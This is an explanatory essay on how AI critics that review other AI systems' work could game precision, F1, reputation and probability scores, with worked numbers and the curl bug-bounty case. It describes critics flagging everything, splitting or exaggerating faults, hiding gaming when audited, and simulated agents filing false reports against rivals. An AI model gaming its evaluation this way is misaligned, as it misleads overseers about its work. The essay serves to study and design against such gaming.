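# How AI critics could game track-record and reputation metrics

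## What does a critic's track record measure, and what does it miss?

An AI critic is an AI system tasked with finding faults in another AI system's work or plans. The other system, called the proposer, might produce a software patch, a mathematical proof or a plan for building a factory. The overseer is the person or system that hears both sides and decides. The critic raises a flag when it states that a particular item has a fault, and later events or a careful check may show whether the flag was right. A critic's track record is the stored history of its flags, approvals and forecasts, together with what turned out to be true. Some designs compute a single number from that history, called a reputation, and use it to decide how much weight to give the critic's next objection or how much work to assign it. A critic can raise this number by reviewing better, but it games the metric when it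 raises the number in ways that leave the review no better or make it worse.

### Proposer, critic and overseer

In February 2023 Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, described the open agency model, which divides up work that AI safety research had long pictured a single powerful agent doing, from making plans to carrying them out. Generative models propose diverse plans, diverse critics help select among them, and separate agents carry out the chosen steps within budgets and schedules. A very capable model could fill any of these roles. In Drexler's 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, humans choose the plans, advised by AI systems that compete to identify problems. He kept that division in a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. He argues that such a structure can produce trustworthy results from components that nobody trusts individually.

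Some existing systems pair critics with an overseer. In *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026), a critic either accepts each candidate answer, sends it back for revision, or escalates it to an engineer with a list of the checks it failed. A human can override the critic. The overseer can also be an AI. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a model in the role of chief executive found a gap in a proof and referred it to the critics, one of which reported that the lemma was false.

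The most useful reviews in *Avalon-M1* reported something concrete, like a counterexample, a recomputed number, or a bug. An overseer can check a counterexample without trusting the critic. A critic's track record helps with harder objections that the overseer cannot check, such as a warning that a plan will fail in two years or that a chemical process has a hazard only a specialist would recognise. If 60 of the critic's last 100 comparable warnings proved right, the overseer has a reason to listen even without understanding the objection.

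A critic's history also reveals patterns that no single flag can. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated competing AI agents that could report one another for breaking rules. A reliability score built up over each agent's reports could separate occasional mistakes from systematic abuse, which penalties decided report by report could not do. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a protocol for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, in which agents with better records get more voting weight. In a simulation of 100 agents, that weighting raised the precision of the group's decisions by 3.2 percentage points under moderate adversity and by 6.9 under heavier stress. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) would go further by using records to decide which agent gets which job and how much access comes with it.

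Keeping a lasting record conflicts with one part of Drexler's design. He lists repeated decisions with observable actions among the conditions that make collusion between AI systems easier, and he favours "history-blind, single-move decisions". When an overseer keeps score, what a critic flags now has consequences later. This weakens the protection against collusion less if the critic never sees its own record, and Johnson points out that many agents keep no memory between interactions, so the surrounding system has to hold the record and enforce any consequences. But developers can still train such a critic on its past scores, which lets its history shape its behaviour.

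### Scoring a review

Suppose every item either has a serious fault or is sound, and the critic either flags it or approves it. Flagging a faulty item is a correct flag, and flagging a sound one is a false alarm. Approving a faulty item is a miss, and approving a sound one is a correct approval.

Now take 1,000 proposals, 100 of them faulty. The share of faulty items, here 10%, is the base rate. An honest critic of decent skill catches 70 of the faults and raises 45 false alarms:

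| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic flags | 70 correct flags | 45 false alarms | 115 |
| Critic approves | 30 misses | 855 correct approvals | 885 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The usual metrics all come from this table. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 70/115, or 61%. Recall is the share of real faults that the critic flags, 70/100, or 70%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

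F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.65

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the smaller of the two, so a critic with perfect precision and 2% recall gets an F1 of only 0.04. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, which here is (70 + 855)/1,000, or 92.5%.

A critic that approves all 1,000 proposals is right about the 900 sound ones, so its accuracy is 90%. Its recall is zero, and its precision is undefined because it raised no flags. A critic that finds 70 serious faults is only 2.5 percentage points more accurate.

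The honest critic in this example is much better than AI code reviewers appear on recent benchmarks. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports 25–38% precision and 12–20% recall for its own system. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had 23–29% recall but only 7–8% precision with two of the models tested. With Claude 4.8 Opus it was more selective, with 16% precision and 13% recall. The comparison is loose because these figures count individual comments, while the example counts whole proposals, and because a comment that matches nothing in the answer key lowers precision even if it is right.

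Precision also depends on how many items are faulty. The critic in the example flags 70% of faulty items and 5% of sound ones (45 of 900). With the same detection rates but a more careful proposer, who makes 20 faulty proposals in 1,000, it catches 14 faults and raises 49 false alarms, so its precision drops to 22%. With a sloppy proposer who makes 300 faulty proposals in 1,000, it catches 210 faults and raises 35 false alarms, so its precision is 86%. *OS-Themis* (2026) notes that when a critic grades AI agents operating graphical interfaces, the precision of its success verdicts likewise varies with how often the agents succeed.

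### Where the score departs from the aim

An overseer wants a critic's reviews to improve decisions by more than the reviews cost. Suppose a missed fault costs 10 units, investigating a flag costs 1, and every investigation reaches the right answer. The honest critic then saves 700 units and costs 115, a net gain of 585, while the silent critic gains nothing. Accuracy reflects little of this difference because it counts a miss and a false alarm as equal errors. If each flag instead cost 7 units to investigate, the investigations would cost 805 units and the honest critic would do net harm, with the same precision, recall and F1 as before. The same two costs determine whether flagging everything is worthwhile. Some metrics account for part of this. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of AI code reviewers, adds a severity-weighted F1 in which a critical finding counts four times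 as much as a medium one, and a low-severity finding counts half as much as a medium one. This metric still omits the cost of checking a flag.

A critic's objection may be correct and accepted by the proposer, yet leave the main decision unchanged. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a critic reviewed AI agents that were choosing a research question. It raised 21 to 26 points per run and the agents adopted most of them, but it never changed which candidate they chose. It did contribute by changing how they compared or measured the chosen question. In one run, for example, it moved the evaluation to false alarms and misses on held-out data. A count of adopted points would give the critic the same credit if every point had only corrected wording.

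A second gap is that an overseer can score only settled claims, meaning those that somebody has established well enough as true or false. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 real code changes, each of which had introduced one known defect. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the known defects, though 78.0% of its comments were rated useful, and the best systems found about a third of the defects. A record built from usefulness ratings alone would have made Gemini Code Assist look like a solid reviewer. The detection rate is also incomplete, because it gives no credit for finding other real defects in the same change. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), the answer key consists of comments that human engineers wrote when they reviewed the code, so it omits any faults they overlooked, which are the ones an overseer most needs a critic to find.

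A track record also depends on how claims get settled. In Johnson's protocol, a vote improves an agent's record when it matches the final decision, so the record partly measures agreement with the group, and a lone objector who was right loses standing. Johnson adds a bonus for disputes that lead the group to retract something, but this helps only where somebody reopens the case. The people or models who settle claims also disagree with each other. When three expert developers labelled 60 review comments for Pereira and colleagues, agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, and an AI judge matched their majority 71.7% of the time. Chishti and colleagues therefore want each entry in a record to include the kind of task and the strength of the check. In their example, one agent has a 92% success rate on 500 debugging jobs checked by automated tests, and another has 85% on 30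 security audits checked by experts, so the second record is the better guide for the next security audit.

Unlike exam candidates, critics can often choose their questions. They decide which faults to allege, how specific to be and when to speak. A critic can therefore improve its track record without getting better at finding faults. It will have high precision if it flags only the faults it finds easiest, and it will seldom be wrong if it waits until a fault is nearly obvious.

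A critic's score also depends on whose proposals it reviews. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B but 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make superficial errors, while a strong model builds a coherent argument on an early mistake. An overseer who ranks two critics that reviewed different proposers may therefore mostly be ranking the proposers. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of automatic checkers used in training and concluded that a checker's errors shift as the system it checks improves. A critic's past record may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will review a newer proposer.

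How often a critic flags work depends on both its ability to tell faulty items from sound ones and its threshold, or how suspicious it must be before it objects. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured the two separately in AI overseers that read work alongside a trace of how it was produced. With the trace, their ability to detect errors stayed about the same, but their threshold fell. They were already catching the errors, so the extra rejections fell on correct work. A critic in that position would lose precision because of how the work was presented.

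### Gaming with and without intent

A critic games its score deliberately when it works out what would raise the score and does it, knowing that this won't improve the review. Training can produce much of the same behaviour without any such reasoning, because developers who train a critic on its score reinforce whatever scored well, including habits unrelated to finding faults. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that such training optimises what the checker rewards, regardless of what the designer intended.

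The effect is easy to produce by changing a critic's reward. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) trained a small model to judge mathematical answers and varied only the weights in its reward. When the reward favoured rejection in doubtful cases, the model's approvals became more reliable, but it approved fewer of the correct answers. Reversing the weighting reversed both changes. *PaperCritic* (2026) trained a reviewer of scientific papers on a reward with several parts. Removing the part for sound points sharply reduced precision, and removing the part for coverage sharply reduced recall. Precision fell by 27 percentage points when a weaker model judged soundness during training.

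Selection can have the same effect without any training. Suppose an overseer tries 100 critics that differ only in how readily they raise objections, and keeps the ten with the highest precision. Those ten will mostly be critics that rarely object, even though none of them changed its behaviour or detected that it was being compared with others.

Another case falls between these and is harder to classify. Some of Ye and Steinhardt's agents came from models fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, material unrelated to the simulations. Nobody had trained or told them to misuse the reporting system. In the two settings where removing any competitor helped them, they filed a much larger share of false reports than the well-behaved agents did, and some discussed using reports to eliminate rivals in their written reasoning. In the third setting, a shared fishery, their reports were mostly accurate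 because it was in their interest to report overfishing. Ye and Steinhardt call these agents "unintentional" bad actors, which describes the people who deployed them, but the agents' own behaviour looks strategic.

When a critic passes over a fault to protect its precision, the fault does the same damage whether the critic acts deliberately or from a trained habit, but the overseer's options differ. A trained habit will probably show up on audited items as well as on others, and changing the reward may remove it. A critic that games on purpose may behave well whenever it recognises an audit. Reading its reasoning won't always reveal the gaming because, as Ye and Steinhardt note, an agent need not write its intentions down.

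## What happens when a critic flags everything?

In the running example, a critic that flags all 1,000 proposals catches all 100 faults and raises 900 false alarms, and it can do this without reading any proposals. Its recall is 100%, compared with 70% for the honest critic, which raised only 45 false alarms. An overseer who only counts faults found would also prefer the indiscriminate critic, because it found 100 and the honest critic found 70.

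A critic that flags everything also wins when credit goes to whoever warns first. In a bug bounty, a software maker pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) describes a proposed version in which the reward for a flaw grows over time and only the first reporter collects it. If an honest critic spends a day on each proposal while its rival flags every one as soon as it arrives, the rival gets credit for all 100 faults, including the 70 that the honest critic would have located and explained.

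### How far F1 protects the overseer

F1 does count false alarms, because it combines recall with precision. Write π for the base rate. A critic that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, since a share π of what it flagged is faulty. Therefore

F1 = 2 × π × 1 / (π + 1) = 2π / (1 + π)

A critic that flags everything has an F1 of 0.18 at a base rate of 10% and 0.67 at 50%. The table compares this with the F1 of two critics that read the proposals, each of which flags 5% of the sound ones. The honest critic catches 70% of faults, and the other catches 20%. At a 10% base rate, the second critic's precision is 31%, close to what *OpenCodeReview* reports for its own system.

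| Base rate | Flags everything | Catches 70% of faults | Catches 20% of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

F1 protects the overseer from indiscriminate flagging only where faults are rare enough, and the threshold depends on how skilled the honest critics are. The honest critic that catches 70% of faults outscores a critic that flags everything until the base rate of faults reaches 68%, while the weaker honest critic falls behind at 16%.

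A critic with no information has even more reason to flag everything. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that a critic that gives every item the same chance of being faulty maximises its expected F1 by flagging all of them, whatever the base rate. In the running example, flagging 100 proposals at random gives an expected F1 of 0.10, flagging 500 gives 0.17, and flagging all 1,000 gives 0.18.

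Lipton and colleagues also showed that a critic whose stated probabilities match observed frequencies does best by flagging every item whose chance of a fault is at least half the highest F1 the critic can reach. That threshold cannot exceed 50%, because F1 cannot exceed 1. A critic that can reach 0.65 should flag anything above about 33%, while one that can reach only 0.24 should flag anything above 12%, so training on F1 makes weak critics flag more readily than strong ones. The threshold also depends on the rest of the batch. A critic should flag an item with a 10% chance of a fault if every other item in the batch is less likely to be faulty, but if every other item has a 50% chance, the threshold rises to about a third and the critic should not flag it.

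If an overseer computes F1 for each of many kinds of fault and then averages the results, a critic would gain by alleging the rare kinds that it cannot recognise. Lipton and colleagues found a similar incentive in the tagging of medical articles with 26,853 subject labels. When a system lacked the information to recognise a rare label, maximising the average meant applying that label often.

### When heavy flagging is right

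Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, start from the costs of misses and false alarms, which F1 leaves out. They describe the code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its coding agent, and they want it to report findings that maximise

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

P(correct) is the probability that the finding is right, C(saved) is the loss avoided by catching the fault, C(human verification) is the effort of checking the finding, and C(false alarm) is any further damage from a wrong one. If catching a bug saves 10 units, checking takes 1, and a false alarm does another 1 unit of damage, a finding is worth reporting when it has more than an 18% chance of being right. Even a correct finding can have negative value, as in the team's example of a typo in a comment in somebody's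 private research notebook.

A simpler version, which ignores the effort of checking correct flags, is enough to judge indiscriminate flagging. Let S be the benefit of each caught fault and C the loss from each false alarm. The honest critic is worth 70S − 45C, and flagging everything is worth 100S − 900C. Flagging everything is worth more only if S exceeds 28.5C.

The proposals the honest critic approved give the same number. Of those 885 proposals, 30 (3.4%) are faulty, so flagging them all adds 28.5 false alarms for each extra fault caught. The threshold is higher with a better critic because fewer of the proposals it approves are faulty. If the critic caught 95 of the 100 faults with the same 45 false alarms, S would have to exceed 171C.

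An overseer should want every proposal checked if a missed fault could destroy a chemical plant and a false alarm would waste only an engineer's afternoon. But the overseer can order a full inspection without a critic, so a critic that flags everything deserves no credit for the faults the inspection finds. It would help more by ranking the proposals, so that engineers could start with those most likely to be faulty.

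Heavy flagging wastes effort if S is 10C but is justified if S is 50C, so an overseer who wants to tell gaming from caution has to state the two costs before reviewing starts. They also depend on what the critic is used for. Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitive checkers when training a model to write code, because a missed mistake matters more there than a false alarm. For a reviewer that interrupts human developers, they want fewer false alarms, even if it misses more mistakes. They warn that a single checker used for both jobs may fail at both.

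### AI reviewers under pressure to find more

OpenAI had met this trade-off in an earlier critic. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to critique code. Most of the programs it was trained on contained bugs that contractors had deliberately inserted. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include nitpicks and invented bugs. Models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones, so an overseer who selected critics on recall alone would have tended to pick those that invented more bugs.

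McAleese and colleagues responded by making the balance between thoroughness and accuracy adjustable. For each program, a search produced 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest score, calculated by adding a learned quality score to a bonus for each problem raised. A larger bonus gave more thorough critiques but more spurious claims. The team did not know which setting would be most useful. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

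Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI chose precision over recall for the later Codex reviewer. They accepted somewhat more missed bugs because developers bypass a slow or noisy tool. Developers can still instruct the reviewer to report anything from only the most critical issues to as many findings as possible. When it comments on a change, the author alters the code in 52.7% of cases. The rate was 46% for changes that Codex wrote entirely and 53% for human-written ones.

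A code change is only rough evidence that a comment was right. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalled several times when a comment on old code looked wrong but turned out to be right after an hour of digging. A busier author would have dismissed the comment, and the reviewer's record would have shown a false alarm.

In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a reviewer is pushed to find every bug. CR-Bench is the predecessor of the benchmark they used to test commercial reviewers. They had two OpenAI models review 174 code changes with known defects. In one setup, the model reviewed each change once. In the other, called Reflexion, it was then told to recheck its review for missed bugs and refine its comments. An AI judge classified each comment as a hit on the known defect, another valid suggestion, or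 noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is the number of hits and valid suggestions divided by the number of noise comments.

| Model and setup | Recall | F1 | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 27.0% | 0.063 | 5.11 |
| GPT-5.2, told to find missed bugs | 32.8% | 0.088 | 1.95 |
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 18.4% | 0.059 | 2.89 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to find missed bugs | 27.6% | 0.057 | 0.91 |

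The extra pressure raised GPT-5.2's F1 but cut its signal-to-noise ratio by more than half. The published rates imply that the model caught 10 more defects and made about 160 more noise comments, or 16 for each extra defect. GPT-5-mini caught 16 more defects and made about 550 more noise comments, or nearly 35 for each extra defect. By the cost rule, the second search was worthwhile for GPT-5.2 only if the benefit of catching a defect is more than 16 times the harm of a noise comment. That threshold is too low, because the same rates imply that GPT-5.2 also dropped several hundred valid suggestions.

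F1 also ranks noisy reviewers above a more precise one in the results from *OpenCodeReview*. Claude Code with its two noisiest models gets an F1 of 0.11 to 0.13, although more than nine in ten of its comments matched nothing in the answer key. OpenAI's Codex gets 0.08, with 5% recall and 28% precision. An overseer with little time for checking might well prefer Codex.

Developers reject much of what deployed AI reviewers write. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined how developers responded to CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer. They accepted 36.4% of its reviews, discussed 7.3% and rejected 56.3%, most often because a suggestion was invalid or did not fit the project's practices. The acceptance rate had risen since CodeRabbit's release.

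### curl and the flood of bug reports

Indiscriminate flagging burdens the people who check the flags, as happened at curl, a tool and code library for transferring data that is used in billions of devices and programs. The project began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019. According to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, the awards ran from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. In July 2025 Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that only about 5% of that year's reports were genuine vulnerabilities and about 20% were what he called AI slop. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. Even at the low end, the team spent 30 hours per genuine vulnerability.

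The senders had incentives like those of a critic scored on how many faults it finds. A report with a one in 20 chance of earning $500 is worth $25 on average, and with AI, writing one took almost no effort. Some senders probably didn't make this calculation. Stenberg thought many sincerely believed they were helping, so he doubted that removing the money would stop them.

The senders did have reputations to lose, because curl took its reports through HackerOne, which adds points for valid reports, deducts them for invalid ones, and limits how many reports people with falling scores can submit. Stenberg considered this a mild threat to established users and no threat to new ones, who could open another account a week later. Bans failed for the same reason. According to Brockmeier, Stenberg also made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or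 four reports. Public shaming helped a little. curl closed the bounty at the start of 2026, and early data suggested that even this might not make much difference.

The junk reports then largely disappeared. Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April 2026, 15–16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI, and many of the others identified ordinary bugs. Nearly every report now involved AI. Better tools probably explain most of the change, since maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend. Closing the bounty may also have helped.

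The team was still overloaded despite the reports' accuracy, because they were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Stenberg's later posts, including *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describe maintainers close to exhaustion. The team took no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and since late October it has asked people to file minor ones in public, where others can help assess them. A critic can swamp its overseer even when most of its flags identify real problems, so a precision target alone does not limit the burden.

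### Splitting faults and inflating severity

A critic can raise its precision by flagging each real fault several times. Suppose the honest critic reports each of its 70 faults five times, once for the faulty line and four more times for places where the error shows up. The 280 extra flags give the overseer more to read and reveal no new faults. But the critic now has 350 correct flags and the same 45 false alarms, so its precision rises from 61% to 89%. If the overseer combines precision with the unchanged recall, F1 rises from 0.65 to 0.78.

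The overseer can prevent this by scoring faults instead of flags, counting all the flags that one repair would fix as one fault. But if the overseer also merges separate faults that are merely related, a critic has no reason to look for a second fault beside the first. Stenberg writes that whenever curl announces a fix, researchers use AI to make such searches, looking for similar mistakes nearby and for gaps in the fix itself. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) argues that refusing all credit for true duplicates discourages detailed reports, and notes that ordinary bug tracking encourages people to reproduce a bug. An overseer who values a second opinion could give partial credit for a duplicate, provided that the second critic had not seen the first critic's flag.

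A critic can also raise its score by exaggerating the severity of its findings instead of flagging more of them. Under the weighted F1 in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, a critical finding counts eight times as much as a low-severity one, so a critic that chooses its own labels could get eight times the credit for a low-severity finding by calling it critical. curl's top award was 20 times its award for a minor flaw, and Stenberg said that this was why "every report is labeled critical". In his experience, researchers almost never understate a problem, although innocent mistakes should sometimes err in that direction.

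AI systems exaggerate too, even when nobody pays them per finding. In November 2026, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl a list of 45 vulnerabilities, rating one as medium severity and the rest as low. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no bug at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the weakness it described. The scanner's precision was therefore 91% counting everything that needed fixing, but 11% counting only vulnerabilities. Part of the gap arose because curl had recently tightened its criteria for calling something a vulnerability.

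The usual solution is to have someone other than the critic assign the severity. Google publishes the maximum reward for each type of flaw, but *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) explains that Google's reviewers set the final amount, adjusting for how exploitable the flaw is and how good the report is. At curl, the maintainers decide the severity, and anyone can argue for a different rating.

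Whoever sets the rating may have reasons to set it low. Google pays more for severe flaws, and curl's maintainers have to handle every confirmed vulnerability. Stenberg says he intends to decline more reports because he thinks the flaws do not hurt any actual users. He is probably right about most of them. But a critic whose serious findings keep getting marked down will learn to stop looking for subtle ones, so the overseer should separate rating faults from paying for them or fixing them. It also helps to allow appeals to an outsider. The international system that catalogues software vulnerabilities allows them, which is why curl cannot simply dismiss all its low-severity reports.

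### Charging for false alarms

A penalty for each false alarm directly affects a critic's decision to flag. If a critic gains one point for each correct flag and loses c points for each false alarm, flagging everything scores 100 − 900c, and the honest critic scores 70 − 45c. The honest critic scores higher when c exceeds 30/855, or about 0.035, so even a small penalty defeats the crudest strategy.

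Too high a charge for false alarms makes a critic withhold useful warnings. The charge that matches the overseer's interests is C/S, the loss from a false alarm divided by the saving from a caught fault. If a caught fault saves 10 units and a false alarm loses 1, the charge is 0.1 points. A critic that earns one point per caught fault then gains on average by flagging anything with more than a 9% chance of being faulty. An overseer who is tired of false alarms might charge a full point, which raises that threshold to 50%. The critic would then not flag a proposal with a 20% chance of a serious fault, although flagging it would save the overseer 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units on average.

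Penalising false alarms also requires someone to recognise them. *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges could pick out review comments that sound plausible but are technically wrong. The strongest general model in the test, GLM-5.3, accepted 99% of the correct comments but caught only 21% of the wrong ones. A judge trained for the task caught 38%. Most of the wrong comments were real ones that the researchers had altered, so the rates may differ for critics' own mistakes. An overseer relying on a judge that catches 21% of false alarms would have to make the penalty almost five times as large to keep the average penalty per false alarm the same as if all were caught. That larger penalty would also apply to each correct comment the judge wrongly rejected.

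For critics with no reputation to lose, the overseer could collect the charge in advance as a refundable deposit. People suggested this to Stenberg, who thought it would be hostile for an open project and awkward to run. AI critics could put up future work instead of money. A new critic with nothing to deposit would still be unable to raise a correct warning.

### Limiting the number of flags

An overseer can also ration flags. HackerOne gives three trial reports to anyone who falls short of a programme's reputation requirement. A valid report restores the allowance to three, but one closed as invalid doesn't. Anyone who runs out can't submit to programmes whose requirement they don't meet for 90 days.

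If an overseer applied that rule to every AI critic and settled each flag as soon as it was raised, three false alarms in a row would stop a critic flagging at random in the running example after about four flags on average. The honest critic would last longer, but 39% of its flags are wrong, so it would still reach that point after about 26 flags on average. It raises 115 in a full review, so the rule would probably stop it less than a quarter of the way through. HackerOne avoids much of this problem by exempting people whose reputation meets the requirement. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, requires a minimum score on HackerOne but lets people below it contact its security team by chat, so a critic with a poor record can still deliver a correct warning.

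A fixed total of flags becomes the wrong size when the quality of the proposals changes. An overseer might allow 115 flags per 1,000 proposals because the honest critic needed that many at a 10% base rate. With the sloppy proposer from the earlier example, the same critic finds 210 faults, so at least 95 would go unreported. A budget that grows with each confirmed fault avoids this, as long as the overseer settles the early flags quickly.

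### Requiring evidence

Requiring a critic to prove its claims makes empty flags more work to produce, with no need for a quota. GitHub's *Raising the bar* tells people who report security flaws to supply a working demonstration of the attack, and considers a report incomplete if it says only what a flaw "could" lead to. A demonstration helps only if somebody runs it. Brockmeier describes a junk report to curl that included a demonstration and the output of a fake debugging session, which named a function that did not exist.

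A written explanation is weaker evidence, and asking for one can increase false alarms. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five AI models more than 1,400 short programs, half correct and half buggy, and asked whether each met its requirements. The models rejected correct programs more often when they also had to explain their verdict and propose a fix. Jin and Chen suggest checking the verdict by running the original and repaired programs side by side to see whether the fix changes anything that matters. If a critic has to supply a fix, the overseer can run the same check.

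Demonstrating that a problem is real doesn't show that it matters. Anthropic's scanner supplied programs that reproduced its findings, but most of those findings were too trivial to count as vulnerabilities. Strictly requiring proof also excludes warnings about the distant future, which nobody can demonstrate today, and warnings that nobody can ever test. *AACR-Bench* (2026) reproduces even stricter instructions, which tell a code reviewer to leave out potential issues and anything that calls for judgement, and to flag nothing unless it is certain. A reviewer that followed them would raise few false alarms, but it also wouldn't report a 20% chance of disaster.

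The second stage of *OpenCodeReview* removes a comment only if the code change directly contradicts it, so it keeps comments that depend on code elsewhere. The system made 700 to 1,100 comments across the benchmark and was still more precise than Claude Code. An overseer could also accept unproven warnings at a lower weight and raise the weight when evidence arrives.

Overseers are likely to set all these controls too tight, because a false alarm wastes someone's time today while a missed fault may not surface for years. The same problem arises in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026), which models how anti-spam rules affect a software maker's profits. The maker can count the valid reports it receives, but no records exist from which it could calculate the damage from attacks. OpenAI looks at how often code needs a bug fix after its reviewer has passed it, which reveals the misses that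 somebody later notices. Planted flaws and random audits would reveal others.

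## Can a critic look accurate by reporting the base rate?

Instead of asking a critic to flag faulty proposals, an overseer can ask how likely each proposal is to have a serious fault, then decide for itself which risks are worth investigating. This lets the critic express mild suspicion without risking a false alarm, but it also lets the critic look accurate without reading the proposals. In the running example, where 100 of 1,000 proposals are faulty, a critic can answer "10%" for every one. Its forecasts will match the observed frequency exactly, but they won't help the overseer choose which proposal to open first.

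### Scoring probabilities

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a faulty proposal and 0 for a sound one:

Brier score = (p − y)²

A critic's overall score is its average over all items, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the proposal is faulty and 0.49 if it is sound. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Glenn Brier, who published this rule in 1950, was the first to look for one that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

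The log score is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is again better, and the same 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a platform where people forecast world events, points out that moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and worsens it by 2.3 if not. A critic that gives 0% to a real fault gets an infinite log score, while its Brier score cannot exceed 1.

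Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If a critic believes the probability is q but reports p, its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise.

Simpler rules often fail this test. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and higher scores are better. In an example from Metaculus, someone predicting whether a fair die will show a six averages 0.80 by saying 5%, but only 0.72 by answering honestly with 17%. In the running example, that rule would favour a critic that says 0% about everything.

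Two proper scores can rank the same two imperfect forecasters differently. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 70% and forecasts of 90% and 51%. The Brier score rates the 51% forecast slightly better, while the spherical score, which is also proper, rates the 90% forecast better. An overseer should therefore choose the score before seeing the results.

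### Calibration, discrimination and uncertainty

A critic is calibrated if 10% of the proposals to which it gives a 10% chance of a fault are faulty, 60% of those to which it gives 60%, and so on. Discrimination is how well its forecasts separate faulty proposals from sound ones. A standard formula divides the Brier score into these two qualities and a third term for the items themselves:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

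To calculate the terms, group the items by the probability the critic stated. Suppose it gave probability pⱼ to nⱼ of the N items, and a share fⱼ of those turned out to be faulty. With a base rate of π, the terms are, in the form given by Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*:

- miscalibration = (1/N) × Σ nⱼ(fⱼ − pⱼ)²
- discrimination = (1/N) × Σ nⱼ(fⱼ − π)²
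- uncertainty = π(1 − π)

The critic cannot affect uncertainty, which is largest when half the items are faulty. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to every strictly proper score, including the log score.

In the running example, the honest critic gives a 61% chance of a fault to each of the 115 proposals it would have flagged and 3.4% to each of the other 885. These are the actual shares of faulty proposals in the two groups. The table compares this critic with one that always says 10% and one that reaches the same verdicts as the honest critic but reports them as 100% or 0%. The skill score is a critic's proportional improvement over the base-rate forecast, which has a Brier score of 0.09, and is calculated as 1 − (Brier score / 0.09).

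| Critic | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Honest | 0 | 0.034 | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.37 |
| Same verdicts, stated as certain | 0.019 | 0.034 | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.17 |

The log score gives a similar result. The base-rate critic scores 0.325 and the honest critic 0.208, which gives the honest critic a skill score of 0.36.

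An overseer who looked only at calibration could not tell the base-rate critic from the honest one and would rank both above the overconfident critic, which found 70 faults. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) notes that the base-rate forecast is the only one with both perfect calibration and no discrimination.

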